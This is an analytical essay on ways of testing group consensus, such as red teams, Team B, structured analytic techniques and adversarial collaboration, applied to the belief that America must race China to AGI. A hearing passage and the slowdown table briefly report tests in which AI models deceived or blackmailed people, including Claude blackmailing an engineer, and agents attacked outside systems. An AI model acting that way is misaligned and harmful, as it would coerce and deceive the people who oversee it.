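Janis offered nine remedies for groupthink. The leader should ask every member to raise objections and should describe the problem without hinting at a preferred answer. Separate groups under different leaders should work on the same question, and each group should sometimes split up, deliberate apart and then reconcile its conclusions. *Groupthink Theory* lists the other five:

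- Members discuss the options privately with trusted associates outside the group and report the reactions.
- Outside experts come in from time to time to challenge the core members.
- At least one person at every meeting plays devil's advocate.
- In a conflict, the group spends extra time on the rival's warning signals and writes alternative accounts of the rival's intentions.
- The group holds a "second chance" meeting before it announces its decision.

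These remedies require a few more meetings and reduce secrecy, since more people learn of the plan. The best-supported remedy is for the leader to hold back, given the experiments on directive leaders. Nobody seems to have tested all nine together. They usually fail because the leader follows them only in form, as Kennedy did with Senator Fulbright's objections to the Bay of Pigs plan. Minutes that record an objection but no answer to it are a sign of this.

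A group that took the advice about a rival's intentions seriously would have at least two written accounts of what Beijing wants from AI. This is easy to check if the group's papers become public.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

In devil's advocacy, a leader assigns someone to argue against the favoured plan, whatever that person believes. This takes perhaps an hour of a meeting. In 1990, the management researcher Charles Schwenk pooled the results of earlier laboratory experiments and found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. He found no such clear benefit from dialectical inquiry, which requires a complete counter-plan built on opposite assumptions.

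The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether an assigned critic works as well as a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments. Each participant decided how much compensation to award in a case, and learned on the first ballot that two others also favoured a low sum. In some groups, another member argued for a high one. Participants believed either that this person was sincere or that the experimenter had asked them to disagree. The researchers scripted identical arguments, so only the dissenter's apparent sincerity differed. Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts, and the researchers separated original ideas from paraphrases of what others had said.

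An early comparison of devil's advocates with sincere dissenters suggested that a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. But participants did not know what the advocate really believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore tested three kinds of advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned role, one whose real opinion contradicted it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. The study measured the number and quality of solutions people proposed. Sincere dissent did better than all three, even the advocate who believed the argument but was known to have been assigned it.

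In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a sincere challenger, even a mistaken one, frees others to think for themselves.

Schwenk's and Nemeth's findings are compatible, because an assigned critic can be better than none but worse than one who sincerely disagrees. Both sets of findings come mostly from short laboratory tasks, and a group that produces more and better ideas does not necessarily reach the right decision. Still, a committee considering whether Beijing is trying to reach AGI first (claim 2) can invite a China specialist who doubts the claim, as most do, instead of assigning someone to argue against it.

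Researchers have also begun to use language models as critics. In an experiment published in 2025, Soohwan Lee and colleagues put 48 people into groups of three senior members and one junior member, and had a model supply counterarguments during some discussions. Participants, particularly the junior members, were more satisfied with those discussions and their outcomes. The experiment measured how participants felt, so it does not show that they made better decisions.

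Asking a language model is an easy way to find objections that a group has missed. But if Nemeth is right that sincerity matters, people may discount the model's objections as they would those of an assigned devil's advocate. Asking several models helps less than one might expect, because different models tend to make the same errors. Their training data may also include the essays from which the group learned about China.

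### Red teams, and the exercise that chose its own answer

A red team does the critic's job full time, as a separate group. The CIA's Red Cell, for example, writes short, deliberately provocative papers outside the normal process for agreeing on a text. In a 2010 paper published by WikiLeaks, it asked what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. There is no public record of how often the unit has been right, and one would be hard to interpret because the unit is supposed to explore unlikely possibilities. Its papers fail if busy readers enjoy them but do nothing differently as a result.

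Red teams can also weaken a correct judgment. In 2011 a team reviewed the evidence that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. Its members were less confident than the CIA's lead analysts, who turned out to be right, and one member put the chance at only 40 per cent. One case proves little about red teams in general, but lowering confidence helps only if people were too confident to begin with.

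The best-documented example of rival analysis dates from 1976. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, believed that the official estimates understated the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. The board had some reason to believe this, because from 1963 to 1968 the estimators had repeatedly predicted fewer intercontinental missiles than the Soviet Union built. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted the board's proposal for a competing analysis, but his successor, George Bush, accepted it. Three outside "B Teams" received the same data as the official estimators. One studied missile accuracy, another studied air defence, and the third, which people usually mean by "Team B", studied Soviet objectives under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

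Pipes (1986) writes in *Team B* that he took two names for the team from a list the CIA gave him and proposed the others himself. The CIA turned down two of his candidates but accepted the rest, including Daniel Graham, who had retired earlier that year as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Pipes describes the DIA as consistently more sombre about the Soviets than the CIA. When he asked whether to act as a judge or an advocate, officials told him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the official estimate.

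The minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) record that the members agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief" and agreed that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, including that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. The work then took about three and a half months, with most members offering one to three days a week. They warned in their report that within ten years the Soviets might expect enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly.

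The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) supported outside review but criticised how it was done in this case. The committee found that the membership of the team on Soviet objectives had "predetermined" the outcome, because its members came from one part of the range of opinion. The two technical teams had been more useful, with real give and take between outsiders and officials. The committee also blamed the intelligence agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious opponents.

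Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended it. He argued that its purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose people who disagreed with them. A similar team in 1962, he said, would have consisted of people who had doubted the missile gap. This is a fair reply, since nobody expects a prosecutor to argue for the defence. But a trial also has a defence lawyer of similar standing and a judge, and the 1976 exercise had no equivalent of either.

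Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had examined only the procedure, when an estimate's quality depends above all on whether it is right. Team B does badly by that standard too. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history by the former CIA estimator Raymond Garthoff, concludes that virtually all of the team's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong. The team expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It predicted that economic limits would not constrain Soviet military growth, just after Soviet leaders had slowed the growth in spending. It also had no evidence of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines, and considered that absence ominous rather than reassuring. Treating Beijing's silence about AGI as a sign of a secret programme relies on much the same reasoning.

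Garthoff is not neutral, but the bomber figures do not depend on his opinion. He also reports that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces. The board was reacting to the mistakes of the 1960s, and by 1976 its team was pushing the estimators to raise estimates that were already too high.

Team B proposed repeating the exercise every second year with different members, which would have helped. Another safeguard is to appoint two teams with opposite leanings and a panel to judge between them. A simple check is to show an outsider the list of members before the work begins and ask what the team will conclude. If the outsider can predict the conclusion, the report may still contain good arguments, but the team's conclusion is hardly evidence in itself.

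### Writing down assumptions and rival explanations

After September 11 and the failure over Iraq's weapons, Congress required American intelligence analysts to use structured techniques, which are step-by-step ways of laying out an argument. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND study, describe a CIA paper built around a key assumptions check. Its analysts proceeded roughly as follows:

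1. They identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment.
2. They set out the evidence for and against each one and noted what they did not know.
3. They asked what would follow if the assumption was wrong.
4. They looked for signs that it had once been true but no longer was.
5. They recorded their confidence in each assumption, any dissent, and how much the main conclusion depended on it.

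Applying the check to the claim that slowing down means losing (claim 5) would soon reveal the doubtful assumption that Chinese labs would keep their present speed if American labs slowed.

The check takes little effort and needs no outsiders, but people rarely list an assumption they do not know they are making. The check also depends on what they know. War on the Rocks' *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* argues that generic methods do not help an analyst interpret reports from another country, which requires deep knowledge of its political system. A committee could list "Beijing's plans reveal its priorities" as an assumption and still have no member able to judge it.

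Analysis of competing hypotheses is more elaborate. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, describe its core:

1. List hypotheses that exclude one another and, if possible, cover every possibility. Each gets a column.
2. List the evidence, with one row for each item.
3. Rate how well each item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
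4. Remove items that fit all the hypotheses about equally well.
5. Add up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.

The table can be useful before anyone adds up a score. Suppose the hypotheses are that Beijing is racing to AGI openly, is racing in secret, or mainly wants to spread AI through the economy. The AI+ Initiative doesn't mention AGI, which counts against an open race but fits the other two hypotheses. Chinese executives' statements that they want AGI fit all three. A group would quickly see that much of the evidence people quote cannot distinguish a secret race from no race.

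The scoring is harder to defend. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. B wins because the method ignores the four items that strongly support A. Suppose each of those four was three times as likely to turn up if A was true as if B was, and the last was three times as likely if B was true. If the items were independent, together they would favour A by 27 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 ÷ 3). The method also does not require analysts to consider how likely each hypothesis was at the start, and it lacks a proper definition of "consistent".

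Mandel and colleagues tested it on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had to judge which of four tribes a detained man belonged to. The analysts knew the size of each tribe and how common each of 12 characteristics was in it. A randomly chosen half had just been trained in the method and used it, while the others worked however they liked. Those who used it were better at recognising which clues were useful, but the untrained analysts gave slightly more accurate probabilities. Supporters could argue that the method is meant for messy evidence without exact figures, but they would then need to show that it works there.

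A statistical correction did much better in the same experiment. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of probability, for example by adding up to 100 per cent, and then averaged them across analysts. This reduced the average error by 61 per cent. The method takes almost no extra work if people write down their estimates separately before they talk. Averaging would help less with claim 2, because people who have read the same few sources share errors that do not cancel out.

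Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, Mandel and Philip Tetlock made a broader criticism of structured techniques in 2018. They pointed out that many biases have an opposite, so a technique designed to reduce overconfidence will make an underconfident analyst even less confident. Mandel and Alan Barnes had already found that Canadian analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident. Chang and his co-authors also argued that breaking a judgment into many small ones creates more chances for random error. A table with three hypotheses and 20 pieces of evidence, for example, requires 60 ratings.

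RAND's assessment was more favourable, but it did not measure whether conclusions were right. Artner and colleagues read 63 papers from American intelligence agencies and found that 18 explicitly used a structured technique. Those 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes than the others, but the reviewers knew which papers had used a technique. The earlier trials they cite had mixed results. In a 2004 trial, analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes), but only among people who were not professional analysts.

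Many analysts told RAND that the techniques took too long, and the study warned that they could become box-checking exercises. It describes a paper in which two teams argued for different political outcomes in a foreign country, with no indication of whether the analysts actually disagreed. A completed table shows only that someone filled it in, so earlier versions are better evidence because they show whether the ranking or anyone's confidence changed.

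### Opponents who design the test together

In the methods described so far, one side usually chooses the question or writes the report. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted an alternative called adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a test together:

1. Each side states the other's position in terms that the other accepts.
2. They find a question on which their views lead them to expect different answers.
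3. They write down in advance which results would change their minds, and by how much.
4. A neutral person settles disputes about the procedure and keeps the data.
5. They publish the result together, along with any disagreement that remains.

Adversarial collaboration does not always end in agreement. In 2001 Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig published joint experiments on a common error in judging probabilities, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and still disagreed about what the results meant. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who feared that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and people who thought this very unlikely. After eight weeks both groups' estimates had hardly moved, although they had identified some questions whose answers would narrow the gap slightly.

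These results are disappointing if the purpose is to persuade people, but a consensus deserves more confidence if it survives a test its opponents helped to design than if only its supporters have questioned it. The method takes weeks or months and needs people who are willing to be wrong in public. It fails when the two sides choose a test that could not show either of them to be wrong. For claim 2, a natural test would be predictions that both sides agree to score.

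### A network with no chairman

| Method | Group error it addresses | Independence it needs | Sign that it was done for show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janis's remedies | Groupthink under a directive leader | Some outsiders, and a leader who holds back | The minutes record objections but no answers |
| Devil's advocacy | Lack of criticism in a meeting | Little, which is its weakness | The advocate's points appear nowhere in the final paper |
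| Sincere dissenters | Groupthink, and doubts that people keep to themselves | A career that does not depend on the group | They speak after the decision, or never get a second invitation |
| Red team or rival analysis | Groupthink, and reliance on one reading of the evidence | Its own staff, full access to the data, and members with varied views | An outsider can predict the report from the list of members |
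| Key assumptions check | Premises that nobody has examined | None, though outsiders notice more | Every assumption passes |
| Competing hypotheses | Settling on the first plausible explanation | Ratings that people make separately | The alternatives are ones that nobody believes |
| Averaging separate estimates | Information cascades, and random error | Estimates made before discussion, from different sources | People saw the leader's estimate first |
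| Adversarial collaboration | Group polarization, and tests that favour one side | Real opponents and a neutral arbiter | No possible result would embarrass either side |

The people who believe that America must race China have no common leader who could hold back an opinion or commission a red team. Anyone can publish a critique of the race consensus, but nobody has to answer it. Adversarial collaboration suits such a network best because it needs only a few respected people on each side and a host that both sides accept, such as a university. The participants could begin with a joint key assumptions check, which would show whether they disagree about Beijing, AI or the value of a lead. Other believers and sceptics could then separately and anonymously estimate how likely each disputed assumption is to be true, before they see the participants' conclusions.

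Participants would have to be prominent enough that others would notice if they changed their minds. If a little-known researcher conceded that Beijing was not racing, few people in Washington would revise their views. Prominent people have more to lose, so the host might have to offer them something for taking part, such as a promise to publish their reasons in full whatever the result.

Parts of the network do have someone in charge. The director of national intelligence could order a rival analysis of China's aims, using classified evidence that no university could see, and a congressional committee could ask for one. Whoever commissions the analysis should appoint people who already disagree with one another and name the judges before anyone starts to write.

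## Checking whether the belief in a race has been tested

Nobody appears to have formally tested the whole race consensus in public. People have examined parts of it in essays, war games and congressional hearings, and events since January 2025 have tested some of its supporters' and critics' predictions.

### Essays, war games and exercises

Klaassen and McDonald, Oxford researchers with no role in American policy, wrote the Red Cell paper that the Stimson Center published in January 2026. They dispute the usual form of claim 3, that the first country to reach AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage. They think the country that spreads AI through its factories, ports and hospitals will gain more than the one with the best model, and that China may already be years ahead at this. They also reject claim 5, that slowing down means losing, arguing that people will not use technology they distrust.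 They cite a survey in which 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32 per cent in the United States and other Western democracies. But they still treat AI as a race, and advise the West on how to win an "AI deployment race". Nobody in government had to answer them, and no policy seems to have changed as a result.

Two other groups of experts reached similar views. A panel convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) warned against calling the competition a simple or symmetric race to AGI. In August 2026, CNAS examined what would follow if AGI were imminent or already here. It concluded that AGI would not bring dominance automatically, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. CNAS nevertheless advised Washington to deny China American technology. It also advised preparing to copy or steal AGI if China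 built it first, which makes sense only if the first country's lead is not immediately decisive.

RAND has run the largest series of games. Girven, who works on the project, counts 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours. At two hours each, that is about 13 players per run, drawn from government, research and industry. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had already reached AGI, and it asked for government help.

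The designers wrote a Chinese AGI programme into the scenario, so the game could not test claim 2, that Beijing is trying to reach AGI first. It is more informative about claim 3. Players who believed that the first AGI would bring a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures. Players who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. All the players had received the same intelligence, so their advice depended heavily on a belief that none of them could check. Players also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether such an advantage would last, which suggests that many of them were unsure.

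A game in Paris challenged claim 4, that America should speed up, deny China chips, or both, more strongly. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers playing Intelligence Rising, a simulation of competition between states and AI companies. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The warning is useful to players who had not considered that risk, but the moderator decides the odds, so the result is evidence of what the game's designers believe.

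The exercise closest to real decisions took place in 2022, the year of the chip controls. According to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, Sullivan brought several agencies together to work through how an AI arms race with China might unfold, from trade wars to real wars and the arrival of AGI. The results are classified, so nobody outside government can tell whether the officials questioned the race itself. Sullivan has acknowledged that the exercise did not consider that Washington might later roll back the controls, as Trump partly did. Though he supports the controls, Sullivan has been willing to consider several futures. He and a co-author, Feldman, have since set out eight scenarios for the competition, which he discussed on PBS in February 2026.

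On 21 July 2026, members of two House committees also played Washington in an exercise run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The exercise concerned cyber defence, and the organisers took the race as given. CSIS's *Red Kraken* interprets a speech that Xi Jinping had just given as a declaration that China intended to dominate the United States in AI.

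### Thirteen witnesses at four hearings

Congress held four hearings on AI and China between June 2025 and April 2026, with 13 witnesses in all. Two of them clearly disputed one of the five claims. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Miller (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that he doubted AI was heading for "an AGI threshold", a sudden leap in progress. Claim 3 is much weaker without such a leap. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan (2026) told the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the goal of Chinese policymakers was not AGI. Both supported export controls, and none of the 13 witnesses advised America to stop competing.

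The count rises to four if it includes witnesses who complicated the premise without rejecting it. The transcript of the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) records two of them. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, distinguished an ordinary contest for commercial and military power from a race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" and thought might require narrow talks with China. The defence strategist Thomas Mahnken said that it was difficult, if not impossible, to predict how the competition would develop, and described China as a fast follower. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said without offering evidence that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI".

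Committees choose both the witnesses and the title, which limits what a hearing can test. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party". The listed witnesses were Matt Pottinger, who served under Trump; Jon Finer, who served under Biden; and Oren Cass, an economist. Cass told the members that adversaries should not get advanced computing power, then revealed that he had copied the passage word for word from the Trump administration. He was criticising officials for departing from their own policy, not for believing in a race.

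Finer (2026), in *Written Statement of Jon Finer*, recalled the hopes people had for China when he moved to Hong Kong in 2001, and said that many assumptions from that time had proved "just plain wrong". He took this as a warning against complacency. It is equally a reason to check the assumptions that replaced them, because the earlier ones proved wrong even though informed people agreed on them.

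The hearings changed what members asked about. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) opens by saying that America can win the race to powerful AI and that winning is not enough without safety. At the same hearing, the Republican Neal Dunn asked Clark about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. A commentator quoted in *Congress Asks Better Questions* called the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held. But in December 2025, MeriTalk reported that senators of both parties agreed that more must be done to prevent China's rise in AI. Members had begun to worry about losing control of AI but were no less sure that they had to beat China.

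The argument has been sharper outside Congress, but no supporter has had to reply. In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, the writer Dan Wang argues that if American labs built superintelligence, Chinese labs would probably follow closely, much as the Soviet Union followed America to the atomic bomb. The institute's Sam Roggeveen answers that being first with the bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War but perhaps much less in the Cold War. Whether there is a race therefore depends partly on whether the present rivalry is more like the Second World War or the Cold War.

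### What R1 did to the predictions

OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, which used the same general approach, four months later. The Cairo Review presents DeepSeek's models as proof that Chinese companies could build advanced AI despite the controls. Miller thought the excitement was overdone. Gregory Allen of CSIS, another supporter of the controls who testified alongside Miller, quoted DeepSeek's founder, who said in July 2024 that money had never been the problem and "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Arbel and Tokson interpret R1 as evidence against racing. They argue that o1 showed rivals which method worked, so the leader's breakthrough helped the followers catch up.

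These readings are partly compatible. DeepSeek could have been short of chips and still caught up quickly, because it knew what to aim for. R1 was also a poor test of strict controls, since DeepSeek had bought Nvidia's H800, a weakened chip that the first version of the rules allowed.

R1 would have refuted a forecast that the controls would keep Chinese labs two years behind, but few supporters had given a number. Sullivan's stated goal, "as large of a lead as possible", set no level that the controls could fall short of. In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, who had helped design the controls, said that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or rapidly enough, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*. He may be right, but if supporters take a wide gap as evidence that controls work and a narrow gap as evidence that they were too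 weak, no gap could count against the controls. Critics can make their own view just as hard to test if they treat Chinese success as proof that controls fail and Chinese shortages as an incentive that will make them fail later.

### Kimi K3 and the size of the lead

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the latest in a series of open models. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* that Moonshot was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. That month, according to Defense One (2026), Representative Michael McCaul said that China was three to five months behind and added, "That's not very long, in my judgment."

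R1 came four months after o1, so McCaul's figure suggests that the gap hardly changed in a year and a half. The comparison is rough, because one number is the interval between two models and the other is a politician's summary of briefings. Still, it counts against both the prediction that the controls would leave Chinese labs years behind and the prediction that R1 was the start of a Chinese takeover of the frontier.

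A constant gap in months can hide a growing gap in ability. If AI's abilities doubled every eight months, a four-month lead would make the leader about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If they doubled every four months, the same lead would make it twice as capable. Supporters of racing can therefore say that the lead is becoming more valuable. They can also say that it is too short to risk losing. Opponents can answer that a lead rivals erase in four months is not worth much danger, so a steady lead does not force either side to change its mind.

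### Estimates of China's computing capacity

Miller made a testable forecast. Citing the median of published estimates, he told the Senate that in 2026 and 2027 China would be able to make less than 5 per cent as many of the most advanced chips as the West. He also listed what might prove him wrong about America's lead: software that makes computing power less important, better Chinese chips than expected, a large increase in smuggling, or foreign countries starting to build on Chinese chips.

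Production plans for 2026 mostly support him. Chan reported in April that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips that year and that another company, Cambricon, planned to make 500,000. If the best American chips are about four times as capable, as Chhabra has said, those 1.25 million chips would match roughly 310,000 American ones. Allen described a single American data-centre cluster whose owner planned to expand it beyond a million chips.

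Chan, one of the critics, noted that Chinese-made chips took 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 per cent before 2023. This doesn't contradict Miller, because a country can supply a large share of its own market and still have far too few chips. The two sides disagree about what caused the growth. Chan thinks American controls in Trump's first term and under Biden put China's chip programme into "high gear", and he compares that programme to the Manhattan Project. Allen replies that controls increased Beijing's desire for self-sufficiency, which is different from achieving it. China came to dominate solar panels without such controls. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, has been stuck for years at a level of technology that foreign rivals have surpassed.

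Allen also cites the memory-chip maker YMTC. In 2019, before any significant controls applied to the company, it had more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, working to replace American equipment. He presents this effort as a response to America's 2018 controls on another Chinese company, ZTE, and says YMTC feared future controls. He and Chan therefore agree that American policy made China want its own chip industry more, but disagree about how much this sped up the industry's development.

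China's chip production over the next few years will be a better test. According to Chan, Chinese factories aim to raise production of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) a year to 100,000 by about 2028. If they succeed, Miller's forecast of a lasting lead would look doubtful. If production stayed near 20,000, critics would have less reason to say that controls speed China up.

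### A key assumptions check on racing

Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, complains that people debate whether to race while paying little attention to the premises. The table applies the check to the five claims. The last column lists results that would refute or nearly refute each claim.

| Claim | Best evidence for it | Best evidence against it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
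| 1. China is a serious competitor in AI | Its best models are months behind, and it has skilled researchers and plenty of electricity | It makes few advanced chips, and its labs learn partly from American models | Chinese labs fall two years behind and stay there |
| 2. Beijing is trying to reach AGI first | Company leaders want AGI, some cities fund it, and the Five-Year Plan mentions it | The main AI plan omits it, and no known state programme aims to get there first | Internal records showing that the leadership considered such a race and decided against it |
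| 3. The first to AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage | AI that improves AI could turn a small lead into a large one | Rivals copy breakthroughs in months, and cyberattacks cannot easily disable many nuclear weapons | One country reaches AGI by an agreed test, and its rival follows before losing its nuclear deterrent |
| 4. America should speed up, deny China chips, or both | Chinese executives say that a lack of chips holds them back | Controls encourage a rival chip industry, and a faster leader gives followers more to copy | Chinese labs close the gap using chips that the controls led China to develop, or American haste causes a disaster |
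| 5. Slowing down means losing | The lead may be only three to five months | Followers who copy would slow down too, and both countries could slow together | American labs slow down for longer than their lead and are still ahead afterwards |

Claim 2 is the hardest to refute, because a government can hide a programme. Claim 3 is nearly as hard, because the decisive evidence would come only after someone had built AGI. Most of the urgency comes from these two claims. But the claim with the best evidence, that China is a serious competitor, is compatible with an ordinary rivalry between large economies.

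Mateusz points out that the list omits two premises: that American dominance would be good, and that racing would still be America's best choice after China responded. He also questions how much control a technological lead brings. His example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have driven off outsiders who tried to make contact. Modern states could easily overpower them, but only by means those states consider morally unacceptable. Mateusz admits that the comparison is loose, partly because nobody has much to gain from the island.

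Suppose someone thinks each of the five claims is 80 per cent likely, given that the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 59 per cent. A person can therefore find every claim convincing and still have good reason to doubt the whole argument.

This number depends on how finely one divides the argument. Splitting claim 4 into two steps of 80 per cent each would lower the total to 26 per cent, even though nothing about China had changed. Some versions of the argument also need fewer steps. Aschenbrenner's case for racing doesn't require Beijing to be racing already, so it rests on four claims, which at 80 per cent each give 41 per cent. The case for chip controls alone might need little more than claim 1.

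Even a correct figure of 33 per cent would not be enough to decide policy. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, because the loss would be ruinous and the premium is small. If p is the chance that racing prevents a loss of size L, and C is the expected harm from racing, then racing is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C. For example, if L is 100 and p is 33 per cent, racing is worthwhile when C is below 33.

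But racing may make an accident or a war more likely, whereas paying an insurance premium does not make a fire more likely. If racing added ten percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe as bad as the one it was meant to prevent, C would be 10. Racing would still be worthwhile if p were 33 per cent, but not if p were 5 per cent.

### The same check on slowing down

The argument for slowing down also has several steps, and the people who make it do not always spell them out.

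| Claim | Best evidence for it | Best evidence against it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI built at the present speed could cause a catastrophe | Models have deceived and blackmailed people in tests, and agents have attacked outside systems | Many of the tests were artificial, and no catastrophe has happened | A method that reliably controls much more capable systems |
| 2. Extra time would make AI much safer | Researchers can now study dangerous behaviour in real models | Nobody has measured how much safety a month buys | A long delay that brings no improvement on agreed safety tests |
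| 3. Governments can slow companies down and check that they comply | Frontier training needs huge data centres, which are hard to hide | Research can continue while a training run waits, and methods of verification are immature | Inspectors miss a large secret project in a trial |
| 4. China would slow down too, or remain behind | Its labs learn from American ones, and the two governments are talking | They have agreed to exchange views, not to limit speed | American labs slow down and Chinese labs overtake them |
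| 5. Slowing down would not create a worse danger | A country that falls behind can copy the leader and recover | If AI improves itself, lost months may be permanent | A less careful developer takes the lead and keeps it |

The case for slowing down also depends on several claims, and five claims at 80 per cent each multiply to 33 per cent. Anyone who dismisses the case for racing because its steps multiply to a low number has to treat the case for slowing down the same way. The insurance argument also works for both, since a small chance of losing control of AI can justify a slowdown and a small chance of permanent Chinese dominance can justify a race.

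Some evidence bears on both tables. DeepSeek's quick follow-up to o1 weakens the idea that being first brings lasting control, and suggests that a country that slowed down could recover. Evidence that AI is rapidly improving itself has the opposite effect, because rapid self-improvement makes a small lead more valuable and a lost one harder to regain. It also strengthens the first claim for slowing down, since people would have less time to notice and correct a dangerous system, so this evidence makes the choice more important without settling whether to race or slow down.

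In December 2025 RAND described a study that treats the decision whether to race as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each country speeds up for fear that the other will, although both might be better off slowing down. If both governments concluded that the dangers of haste outweighed the benefits of being first, they would have reason to cooperate. The result therefore depends on how bad each government thinks the outcomes are. For example, if racing reduced the chance of permanent Chinese dominance by five percentage points but raised the chance of losing control of AI by three, it would be the better choice only for someone who thought losing control was less than about 1.7 times as bad as Chinese dominance.
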